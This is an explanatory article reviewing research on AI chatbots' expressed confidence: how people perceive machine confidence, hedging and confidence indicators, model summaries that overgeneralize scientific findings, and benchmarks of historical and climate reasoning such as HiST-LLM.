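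The researchers generated the choices and response times of both the person and the supposed robot from the same earlier human participant's results, so only the description and the picture differed. Participants still rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7. This gap of 8.5 points is nearly as large as the one between correct choices (55.3) and incorrect ones (44.6). Participants also attributed more confidence to faster choices.

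The effect persisted when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a "computer algorithm", and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. In that task, ratings did not depend significantly on whether the choice was correct, presumably because many participants didn't know the answer. People who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar also can't tell which answers are wrong, so their beliefs about the machine probably affect their judgments more.

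Two other experiments help explain the effect. When the task was naming the emotion on a face, ratings of the human and the algorithm did not differ significantly. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants attributed more confidence to the one that had done better before. A belief about ability is therefore enough to produce the difference.

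None of these agents used words, so the experiments don't show how much a "possibly" would reduce the confidence people attribute to a chatbot. People's beliefs about AI may also have changed since Colombatto and Fleming registered the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release.

People don't always defer more to an AI that sounds more confident. PsyPost describes an experiment with an AI lie detector in which participants pushed back harder the more confidently it called a statement a lie. They also became more suspicious of statements that it confidently called truthful. This may be because people think they are good judges of lying, or because they are reluctant to accuse anyone on a machine's word, and neither reason would apply to a question about an ancient army.

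### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Access to AI can also make people less likely to admit that they don't know something. In experiments from a 2026 preprint co-authored by Valerio Capraro, participants could answer each question or decline to. With access to AI, the share of questions they declined fell from 36% to 6%, and their accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. If both measures are percentages of all questions, wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 84.8%.

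The researchers chose the questions because the model got them wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. On questions that the model usually gets right, accuracy would probably have risen. The fall in withheld answers is more informative. Without AI, people declined to answer more than a third of the time, but they declined much less often when the model gave them a wrong answer. This may have been reasonable, since people who didn't know how the questions were chosen had good reason to follow an adviser that is usually right. But it does mean that they were poor at noticing when the model was wrong.

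The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* appears to describe the same research, though it gives different figures for admitting ignorance, 3% with AI and 44% without. Paying participants who used AI raised their admissions of ignorance by five percentage points, to 8%, and their accuracy by seven, to 16%. Both figures were still much higher for people without AI. The article also mentions earlier work at Wharton, in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than those who worked without AI, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

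### Labels, percentages and sources

A chatbot's interface could show confidence separately from the text. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) at the University of Copenhagen and Meta studied how people react to such indicators. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All were regular AI users in the United States.

In the survey, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking a chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

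The interviews suggest caution about percentages, because interviewees understood them in different ways. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings within the same interview. A reader who takes "85%" to mean "already checked" will trust the answer too much even if the system is perfectly calibrated.

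In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw no indicator. The rest saw a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. One such sentence included the words "not many sources list these same instructions" and a suggestion to double-check.

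Participants rated the answer from 1 to 5, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again. The table covers everyone who saw an indicator of high or low confidence.

| Group | Perceived accuracy, before the reveal | Change in trust after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 | −0.57 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 | −0.41 |
| Answer correct | 3.77 | +0.45 |
| Answer incorrect | 3.62 | −1.42 |

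Before participants learned which answers were correct, they rated the chatbot's answers about 0.15 points less accurate when it expressed low confidence. They rated wrong answers lower than correct ones by about the same amount, and both effects are tiny. The type of confidence indicator also made little difference, and perceived accuracy was often no different from that of the group with no indicator.

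After the reveal, trust no longer differed significantly between types of indicator, but readers trusted correct answers far more than incorrect ones. This is reasonable, because a confidence label adds nothing once the reader knows the answer. The small effects before the reveal are more relevant to ordinary use, where nobody reveals the answer and, for an unsettled question about the past, nobody can.

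Warren and colleagues found that trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence in a wrong answer. They conclude that a confident error violates the expectation the indicator created. The fall may have been larger partly because high confidence had raised trust to begin with. The experiment paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators carried no information about whether an answer was right. It can therefore show how people react to an indicator, but not whether a well-calibrated one would help them. Participants also made no decision based on the answer, which may have given them little reason to pay attention.

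### When every answer is hedged

A hedge helps a reader find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A developer might hedge everything if confident errors reduce trust, but those hedges would not help readers find the errors. Warren and colleagues do suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable, because people see following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice.

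Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. It could hedge none of them, all of them, or 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| Habit | Answers hedged | Right, if hedged | Right, if not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0 | – | 70% |
| Always hedges | 100 | 70% | – |
| Hedges selectively | 32 | 44% | 82% |

With either of the first two habits, the wording leaves the reader's confidence in each answer at 70%. The selective model still states 12 wrong answers without a hedge and hedges 14 right ones. But a reader with time to check 32 answers would find 18 of the 30 errors by checking the hedged ones, and only about ten by choosing at random.

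Uniform hedging can look like good calibration, just as a constant percentage can. If a model that is right 70% of the time wrote "probably" in every answer, and readers took the word to mean 70%, its expressed confidence would match its accuracy.

Constant doubt also leads people to discard good answers. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a system's low-confidence and miscalibrated recommendations led users to reject even accurate ones. Users found the system more useful when its confidence was high, but also when its confidence was well calibrated. Selective hedging has a similar but milder effect. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance on AI but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

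When a model is wrong most of the time, putting a warning on every answer is more accurate than sounding sure of every answer, and it may persuade some readers to look elsewhere. But it doesn't show them which claims need checking. If a chatbot wrote "possibly" before both claims about professional soldiers at Monte Albán, it would understate the evidence for the earlier period, which Seshat labels "Confident", and readers still couldn't tell that the claim about the later period is an inference.

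## Chatbot summaries that claim more than the studies did

Researchers usually state the limits of their evidence: who took part, what dose they received, how long the trial lasted, and whether a result "may" hold or does hold. A model summarising the study only has to keep those limits, rather than judge the evidence from scratch. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Summaries from six of the ten models contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did.

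A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and it added a claim of safety that was not in the stated conclusion.

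### Three ways to broaden a claim

Suppose a trial reports that "the 120 nurses who napped during night shifts made fewer medication errors than the 115 who did not," and a chatbot summarises this as "Napping during night shifts reduces medication errors." The summary turns a past result in one group into a present-tense claim about everyone.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features in the results that each text reported:

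- A generic describes a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75%", as in "Nurses who nap make fewer errors".
- A present-tense claim extends a past result to the here and now, for example by changing "made" to "make".
- An action-guiding claim recommends something, as in "Hospitals should let nurses nap".

A text with any of these features counted as "generalized". The first two overlap, because generics are in the present tense by definition. When simply asked for a summary, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in at most 3% of cases, so most of what Peters and Chin-Yee measured is a change of grammar. Two experts coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them with high agreement.

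### Rates by model and prompt

The researchers tested all ten models on 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals; 20% of the abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries that had one. The researchers tested the newer models in the second round, in March 2025.

| Model | Group | Simple request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
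| Claude 2 | Older | 19% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 89% | 76% | 93% |

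The published headline, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, comes from subtracting the abstracts' 20% from these figures. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice the abstracts' and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's, which they count among the six models that did differ significantly.

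They also tested the older models on 100 abstracts from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. Subtracting the medical figures from the totals shows that 88 of these abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, compared with 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. For the older models, nearly all the broadening happened in medicine, where journals tend to report results in the past tense.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made their summaries more likely to overgeneralize, for every model that received this request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Another possibility is that it produced longer summaries. A single broad claim was enough for a summary to count as "generalized", so longer summaries had more chances to include one, and the study's regressions didn't adjust for length.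 In an interview with Healthcare in Europe, Peters said that the findings "prove the opposite" of the assumption that such a request makes summaries more reliable. That claim is too strong, because the study tested only one wording of the request and used one measure of reliability.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, which would take a rate of 50% down to 19%. However, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when five models rewrote scientific and medical sentences. The models changed the certainty of the original more often at temperature 0, mostly by raising it. The two studies used different models and measures, so lowering the temperature is not yet a dependable way to prevent overstatement. Many chatbot apps also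 don't let users change the temperature.

### What "nearly five times" means

Peters and Chin-Yee also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles that specialists had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The paper describes the chatbot summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the specialists' to contain broad generalizations, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

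The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $p_1$ is the rate among chatbot summaries and $p_0$ the rate among human ones, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates, $p_1/p_0$, when events are rare, but much larger when they are common. If 25% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 62% of the chatbot summaries did, or two and a half times as many. If the human rate were 50%, the chatbot rate would be 83%, well under twice as many.

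The same confusion affects the claim that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise. For the medical papers, the rates were 89% for the summaries and 20% for the abstracts, a ratio of about 4.5. The corresponding odds are 8.1 and 0.25, an odds ratio of 32. The regression, which also adjusts for prompt and temperature, gives an odds ratio of 39.

The 4.85 is also an average over models with very different results. The regression coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six batches of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, so a different mix of models would have produced a different average. The comparison included no Claude model.

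The specialists and the chatbots had slightly different tasks. *Journal Watch* contributors are experts writing for experts, while the chatbots got a plain request for a summary with a title and no instructions about readers or style. The human summaries are a demanding standard, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might generalise more. Belem and colleagues provide a rough check against looser human writing. In their data, human-written news versions of scientific findings differed in certainty from the original in 24% of cases, compared with 44–75% for models asked to rewrite findings as news. This comparison wasn't controlled either, but it suggests that the gap isn't limited to *Journal Watch*.

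### Fair simplification or error?

Peters and Chin-Yee counted every claim in a summary that was broader than in the original text, without judging whether the generalization was justified. In one of their examples, a DeepSeek summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery and cancer. The summary still specified the patients (adults with obesity) and the comparison (no surgery), so a reader loses very little. The dulaglutide summary counts the same in the statistics, but it could lead a doctor to expect benefits at doses or over periods that the trial never tested.

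A general statement is a fair simplification if the evidence supports it beyond the sample and the reader would draw much the same conclusion from the longer version. It is an error if it extends the result to people, doses or periods without good evidence. By that test, the rates in the table overstate the number of serious errors by an unknown amount. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the results as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, which is a stronger claim than the study's measurements support.

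Peters and Chin-Yee reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get the study's own claims, even if a broader claim is true. That is convincing for a researcher comparing trials, but less so for a patient who wants to know what the result means today. As Grawitch writes in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for.

### Models of 2026

In the 2025 sample, newer models mostly did worse. Claude's overstatement rate rose from 19% to 40% over three versions, and LLaMA's from 51% to 89% over two. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters favour confident, widely applicable answers during post-training, but they didn't test this. Later studies found overstatement in newer models too, although they used other measures and don't confirm the trend.

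Belem and colleagues had models summarise and rewrite 500 abstracts. The models made 11–23% of the claims more certain and only 2–4% less certain. LLaMA 3.3 was by far the worst model in the earlier study but among the better ones here, at 12%, so a model's rank depends heavily on whether researchers code tense or certainty. Larger models weren't consistently worse. When rewriting single findings as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty in 50% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%.

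Overstatement also occurs in long reports that draw on many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a model search the documents a report cited for evidence for and against each of its main conclusions, then score how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On one set of questions, the share of materially overstated conclusions was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are probably somewhat high, since a human annotator agreed with the scoring model on only 62% of the conclusions it flagged.

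Some of these systems open few of the documents they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% and otherwise relied on search results, so it may never have seen the limitations it left out. Giving it the full documents and telling it to match its claims to the evidence cut its share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 25%. Neither change worked nearly as well alone. Belem and colleagues likewise found that an explicit instruction to preserve certainty removed most of the bias towards stronger claims, but about 40% of the rewrites still made claims more or less certain.

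Models can often recognise an overstatement when asked about it separately. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked systems including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied research questions from newly accepted papers. Their answers included 43 claims that an earlier paper had nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers one at a time, the systems rejected 31 of the 34. This suggests that much of the failure arises when a model composes its answer, and that checking each cited paper separately could catch it.

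### Weak evidence about health

Many medical reviewers rate the certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE, which recommends standard wording for each level. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains that a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. A summary that drops "may" therefore presents low-certainty evidence as high-certainty.

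Models also have trouble judging the strength of evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave models the same studies that clinical experts had used in their reviews. Most models were overconfident and, unlike the experts, all of them lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings.

Results are better on a narrower task, judging the risk that a trial's design has biased its result. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched the overall judgement of Cochrane, known for its medical reviews, in 57.5% or 70% of cases, depending on which effect of the treatment was being assessed. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found agreement well above that of some pairs of human reviewers, but below the best pairs' rate of roughly 80%. Risk of bias is only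 one of five factors in a GRADE rating, so a model could judge it well and still overrate a small or indirect study.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a similar pattern in an audit of five popular chatbots' answers to ordinary health questions. According to TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, with about a quarter of answers problematic, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where rigorous evidence is thinner. But the last two subjects also have a lot of conflicting advice online, and "problematic" includes incomplete answers as well as overstated ones.

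### Why calibration scores miss the problem

A summary usually includes no probability, so its accuracy can't be compared with a stated confidence level. Asking the model for one wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model turns 100 small trials into 100 general statements like the one about napping, gives each 90% confidence, and 90 turn out to be true. Its expected calibration error is zero, but it's possible that none of the trials established the general claim drawn from it, and readers would be misled about how much evidence there is.

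Fact-checking can miss it too, because every number in a summary may be correct, and each cited source may support part of the conclusion. To detect overstatement, researchers have to compare the summary with its source. Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty as

$$\delta = c(\text{summary}) - c(\text{source})$$

where $c$ is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. A positive $\delta$ means that the summary sounds surer than the source, whether or not the claim is true. In practice they don't measure $c$ directly. They have a model judge which of the two texts sounds more certain, and its judgements were closer to the human consensus than the average individual annotator's.

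Comparing only how certain a summary and its source sound can miss overclaiming, since "this reduced errors in 120 nurses" and "this reduces errors in everyone" can sound equally sure. Checklists can cover more. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions about whether a summary omits words such as "may" and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact. But all these comparisons judge a summary against its source, so one that repeats a study's own exaggeration would pass.

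## Telling evidence from inference in questions about the past

Researchers can check a summary of a study against the study, but a chatbot's answer about an ancient society usually has no single source, so they need another record of how well the evidence supports each claim. The Seshat database provides one for about 600 past societies by marking facts as evidenced or inferred. Hauser and colleagues turned 36,000 of its data points into HiST-LLM, a test that requires models to make the same distinction. The best of the seven models they tested in August 2024 scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%.

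### A question with four answers

Each question names a characteristic, a society and a period, and offers four answers: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. For example, did the army of Magadha, a kingdom in northern India, have battle axes between 450 and 605 CE? The evidence comes from a seventh-century Chinese traveller, who wrote that infantry in the region had trained with battle axes for generations. He was describing a later army, so Seshat's answer is "inferred present".

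The 383 characteristics range from writing and taxation to religious rituals. Hauser and colleagues told each model that it was a history expert, showed it four solved questions, and had it summarise the evidence briefly before choosing an answer.

The four answers are not equally common. "Present" is correct for 47% of the questions, "absent" for 20%, "inferred absent" for 17% and "inferred present" for 16%. A program that always answered "present" would therefore get 47% right without knowing any history. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives each answer equal weight. If $n_k$ questions have the correct answer $k$, the model gets $c_k$ of them right, and there are $K$ possible answers, then

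$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

The program that always answers "present" gets 100% on one group of questions and 0% on the other three, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. A second formula rescales the result so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$\text{adjusted balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{balanced accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

For GPT-4-Turbo, this is (0.460 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.28. The table gives all scores as percentages. The plain accuracies come from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page that lists results for the same seven models.

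| Model | Plain accuracy | Balanced, four choices | Adjusted, four choices | Balanced, two choices | Adjusted, two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 44.7 | 26.3 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2 | 40.8 | 21.1 | 62.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.7 | 39.5 | 19.4 | 62.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.0 | 39.0 | 18.7 | 60.2 | 20.5 |
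| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.4 | 35.6 | 14.1 | 57.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 33.6 | 11.5 | 57.6 | 15.2 |
| Always "present" | 47 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B had lower plain accuracy than the program that always answers "present", but their balanced accuracy was a little above chance.

The paper's abstract and results table give a range of 33.6% to 46.0% for the four-choice test, but the running text gives 37.3% for GPT-3.5 to 43.8% for GPT-4-Turbo. The second range is probably left over from an earlier draft.

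### Two abilities in one score

To answer correctly, a model has to identify both whether something existed and what kind of evidence supports that conclusion. The four-choice score combines these two abilities. A model that always identifies what existed but guesses at random whether the evidence is direct would score 50% on average, and so would a model that always classifies the evidence correctly but guesses whether the thing existed.

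The two-choice test can distinguish a model that knows what existed from one that only grades evidence, because it asks only about presence and absence. The first would score 100% and the second 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 60%. Adjusted for chance, it did worse with two choices (20.0) than with four (28.0). If its only weakness had been the inferred categories, its two-choice score would have been close to 100. The inferred categories added some difficulty for five of the other models, whose adjusted scores were 1.6 to 5.9 points higher with two choices. They made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

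Hauser and colleagues say only that the two-choice test used the "present" and "absent" categories, so they may have dropped the inferred facts or merged them with the evidenced ones. If they merged them, and if a model's errors about existence and about evidence are unrelated, dividing its four-choice score by its two-choice score gives a rough estimate of how often it graded the evidence correctly. The result is about 77% for GPT-4-Turbo (46.0/60.0) and 58% for Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%. On this estimate, the models were mediocre both at knowing what existed and at grading the evidence, and not obviously worse at grading.

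GPT-4-Turbo scored higher on the earliest period, which has left the fewest records, than on the most recent one. It scored 55.3% on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on questions about the years since 1500 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty with the complexity of recent history. The early questions may also be easier because general knowledge is enough to answer many of them. In one solved example, the question is whether a society of about 7500 BCE had written fiction, and writing was not invented until thousands of years later.

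Differences between regions were smaller. GPT-4-Turbo scored 49.2% on Latin America, 44.4% on Europe, 42.6% on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0% on Oceania. The low scores for Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa could reflect facts that are rare in the training text, but that explanation doesn't fit Europe's middling score well. Coverage in the training text and the amount of surviving evidence therefore both predict these scores poorly.

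### The missing count of overclaims

The most relevant error here is presenting an inferred fact as an evidenced one. A researcher could measure it by taking the facts that Seshat marks as inferred and counting how many the model labels "present" or "absent". A model that answered at random would make this error half the time, and the program that always answers "present" would make it every time.

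Hauser and colleagues don't report this figure. A chart in their appendix of how often each model gave each answer shows that GPT-4o favoured the inferred answers for both presence and absence, so it may have been too cautious more often than too bold. But a model can use "inferred" as often as Seshat does and still apply it to the wrong facts. The released dataset, *HiST-LLM* (2025), lists the expected answer to each question and has columns for some of the models, so other researchers may be able to work out the figure.

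Even that count would depend on how Seshat separates evidence from inference. Two of the solved examples about rituals rely on a source having little or nothing about a practice. Detailed works on ritual in Tokugawa Japan hardly mention fasting, and Seshat's answer is "inferred absent". A detailed source on the Akkadian Empire doesn't mention rituals with a risk of death, and Seshat's answer is "absent". Specialists may have had good reasons for treating these cases differently, but a model couldn't learn them from the examples. Some of its errors would therefore be disagreements with Seshat's labels that a second historian might share.

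The instructions may also have affected the models' answers. The general instructions list the answers as A for present, B for absent, C for inferred present and D for inferred absent. In the questions, B is inferred present, C is inferred absent and D is absent. The solved examples follow the order in the questions, so the models probably did too. But if a model followed the general instructions and chose B for "absent", the grader would have scored it as "inferred present".

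HiST-LLM doesn't measure calibration, because the researchers didn't ask the models to state their confidence. They also told the models to answer even if unsure, so we can't tell a confident answer from a guess. A model that chose "inferred present" for Magadha's battle axes showed that it recognised the kind of evidence, but not how sure it was that the axes existed.

### Later tests of historical reasoning

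These results are two years old, and newer models may do much better. Stanford AIMS Lab lists no models beyond the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, notes that researchers have not systematically compared these models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. The HiST-LLM questions and answers have been public since January 2025, so a high score on a new run could mean that the model had seen the answers in training.

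ProHist-Bench, a newer test described in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses longer written answers. Its 400 questions are about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for over 1,300 years. Some questions cover the meaning of a term or the facts about a procedure, while others require an argument from evidence or an essay in the style of an examination candidate. Historians wrote a marking scheme for each question, with 10,891 criteria in total, about 27 per question. Another language model applies the criteria, with penalties for invented facts. Gao and colleagues tested 18 models and found significant weaknesses in even the best of them, especially where sources conflict or the meaning depends on context.

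About 59% of the criteria check whether an answer sets out the right facts. Another 6.7% assess evidentiary reasoning, although each of these carries more weight, and 0.9% assess whether the answer brings together different scholarly views. The historians discarded questions so contested that they couldn't define stable criteria. That is sensible for a test that needs consistent marks, but it removes many of the questions on which a model should admit that the record is inconclusive. Where unsettled points remain, the reference answers list the competing views, so a model can lose marks for giving only one.

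Gao and colleagues tried using language models to help write the reference answers but gave up because the models got historical terms and the causes of events wrong. Historians then wrote every sentence themselves and checked each other's work. An error still survived in one sample question, which equates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign with 1749 instead of 1781.

### How cold was that winter?

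Climate historians also have to infer facts that nobody recorded directly. For the period before thermometer readings, the evidence for a cold January may be a chronicle that mentions a frozen river. Specialists convert such reports into ratings on the Pfister index, which scores each month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) against a local baseline. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested whether six language models could assign these ratings from German historical texts.

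Each model received the same 702 quotations from 1500 to 2000 and was asked for a single number. The error is the model's number minus the specialists' index, so a positive error means the model rated the month warmer than the specialists did. The table shows the average error for three of the models.

| Period | Quotations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
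| 1500–1599 | 60 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 1600–1699 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| 1700–1799 | 60 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | 60 | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| 1850–1899 | 60 | +0.60 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | 253 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | 149 | +0.81 | +0.21 | −0.52 |

On average, all six models made the months before 1800 too cold, and five made the later months too warm. The paper's subtitle, which says that models "overestimate historical warmth", is therefore true only of the later texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too cold by 0.2 points over the whole sample. In all six models, the average error shifted toward warmth by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, so a researcher who used any of them to compare the sixteenth century with the nineteenth would find too much warming.

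The mix of months differed between the older and newer quotations, which could have distorted the trend. But before 1900, each period included equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months, and all six models' errors still rose between the 1500s and the late 1800s. The effect is small, since the year explains only about 1 to 5% of the variation in the errors.

Creanga and Dinu attribute the trend to an expectation, learned from modern text, that the world is warm. But that expectation should make a model's answers too warm in every century, including the sixteenth. The models may instead have recognised old texts by their spelling, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), and expected colder weather. Creanga and Dinu removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations and tested four of the models again. The trend hardly changed, so the models were not simply reacting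 to the dates. However, the old spelling was still there, and Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that some other clues to the period also remained.

The individual errors were much larger than the trend. On texts from after 1900, Gemini's answers correlated with the index about as well as those of a simple word-counting program, at 0.32. But Gemini's average error was nearly twice as large, at 1.72 points against 0.90. It rated a January 1942 report of an ice jam at +2.5, when the index was −3. Showing it three similar quotations with their correct ratings reduced the average error to 1.44.

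Some quotations may not have contained the answer. Gemini rated a report of a flood in July 1983 at about −1, although that month had the highest rating, +3. Such a report may reveal little about the temperature, so a careful reader might give a wide range or no figure at all, but the prompt allowed only one number. Specialised tools such as Ithaca and Aeneas, which restore and date damaged inscriptions, can give a range of dates.

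The study also shows why agreement between models is weak evidence. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and in this test the errors of six models from six companies shifted warmer as the texts became more recent. So if Gemini and GPT-5-mini both rate an 1850s winter as mild, one rating does little to confirm the other.

### Old scholarship in new sentences

Chatbots usually answer questions about the past in a few paragraphs of prose. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, warns that in history they may "falsely present contested interpretations as settled facts". These answers can also be out of date.

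Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, had AI systems generate text and images about Neanderthal behaviour, then used large-scale computational analysis to compare them with published archaeology. The generated material matched poorly because it reflected outdated knowledge and contained cultural anachronisms. The text most closely resembled scholarship from the 1960s.

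Repeating an outdated claim is a different problem from inventing facts. A claim from the 1960s may have had good support when archaeologists made it, and it may appear in many of the books a model was trained on. But those archaeologists lacked later evidence such as the Neanderthal genome, first published in draft in 2010. When a model restates the claim in fluent present-day prose, without a date or reference, readers can't tell that later work may have overturned it.

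Resemblance to old scholarship is a limited test of accuracy, because many findings from the 1960s still stand, and a text can share older work's vocabulary or choice of topics without repeating its mistakes. Neanderthals are also a single subject, and both the evidence and popular images of them have changed a great deal, so the results may be worse than for a field that has changed little. Magnani and Clindaniel propose applying their method to other subjects and periods, which would show how typical the Neanderthal results are.

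### Archive assistants and "instant history"

One remedy for outdated or invented claims is to make the model work from historical documents. Archives have begun to offer chatbots that do this. The European Parliament's Archibot uses Anthropic's Claude, the National Library of Luxembourg has a similar tool, and the US National Archives has piloted one called Archie AI. When a user asks a question, these chatbots search an index of digitised documents, pass the closest matches to a language model, and return a written answer with references.

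In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi accept that AI assistants are useful for finding documents. Traditional searches depend on keywords and catalogue tags. An assistant can find documents that share a theme but no keyword, and people who don't know an archive's vocabulary can ask in their own words. This could open large collections to many more users.

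They are concerned that archives and companies present the same tools as a source of answers about the past. On its page, the European Parliament invites users to "Ask the EP Archives", and the suggested questions have included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, announced that Archibot turns weeks of archival research into "seconds of discovery".

Finn and Khosrowi object that the documents in an archive are not a neutral record, because institutions chose what to write down and keep, and much of what survived did so by chance. Archivists then choose what to digitise, and scanning can introduce errors or lose details such as a change of ink. The assistant selects and interprets the material yet again. A historian, they argue, would search widely, justify the choice of sources, ask who wrote them and why, and compare the findings with other research. An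 assistant goes straight from a few documents to a finished account, so users may come to think that history is simply what is in the documents.

Archibot bases each answer on at most ten documents, chosen from about 75,000 quality-checked files, which make up 5% of the 1.5 million in the archive. If a document in the other 95% contradicts those ten, the answer will not reflect it. Readers can use the references to check where a claim came from, but not to find out what the search missed.

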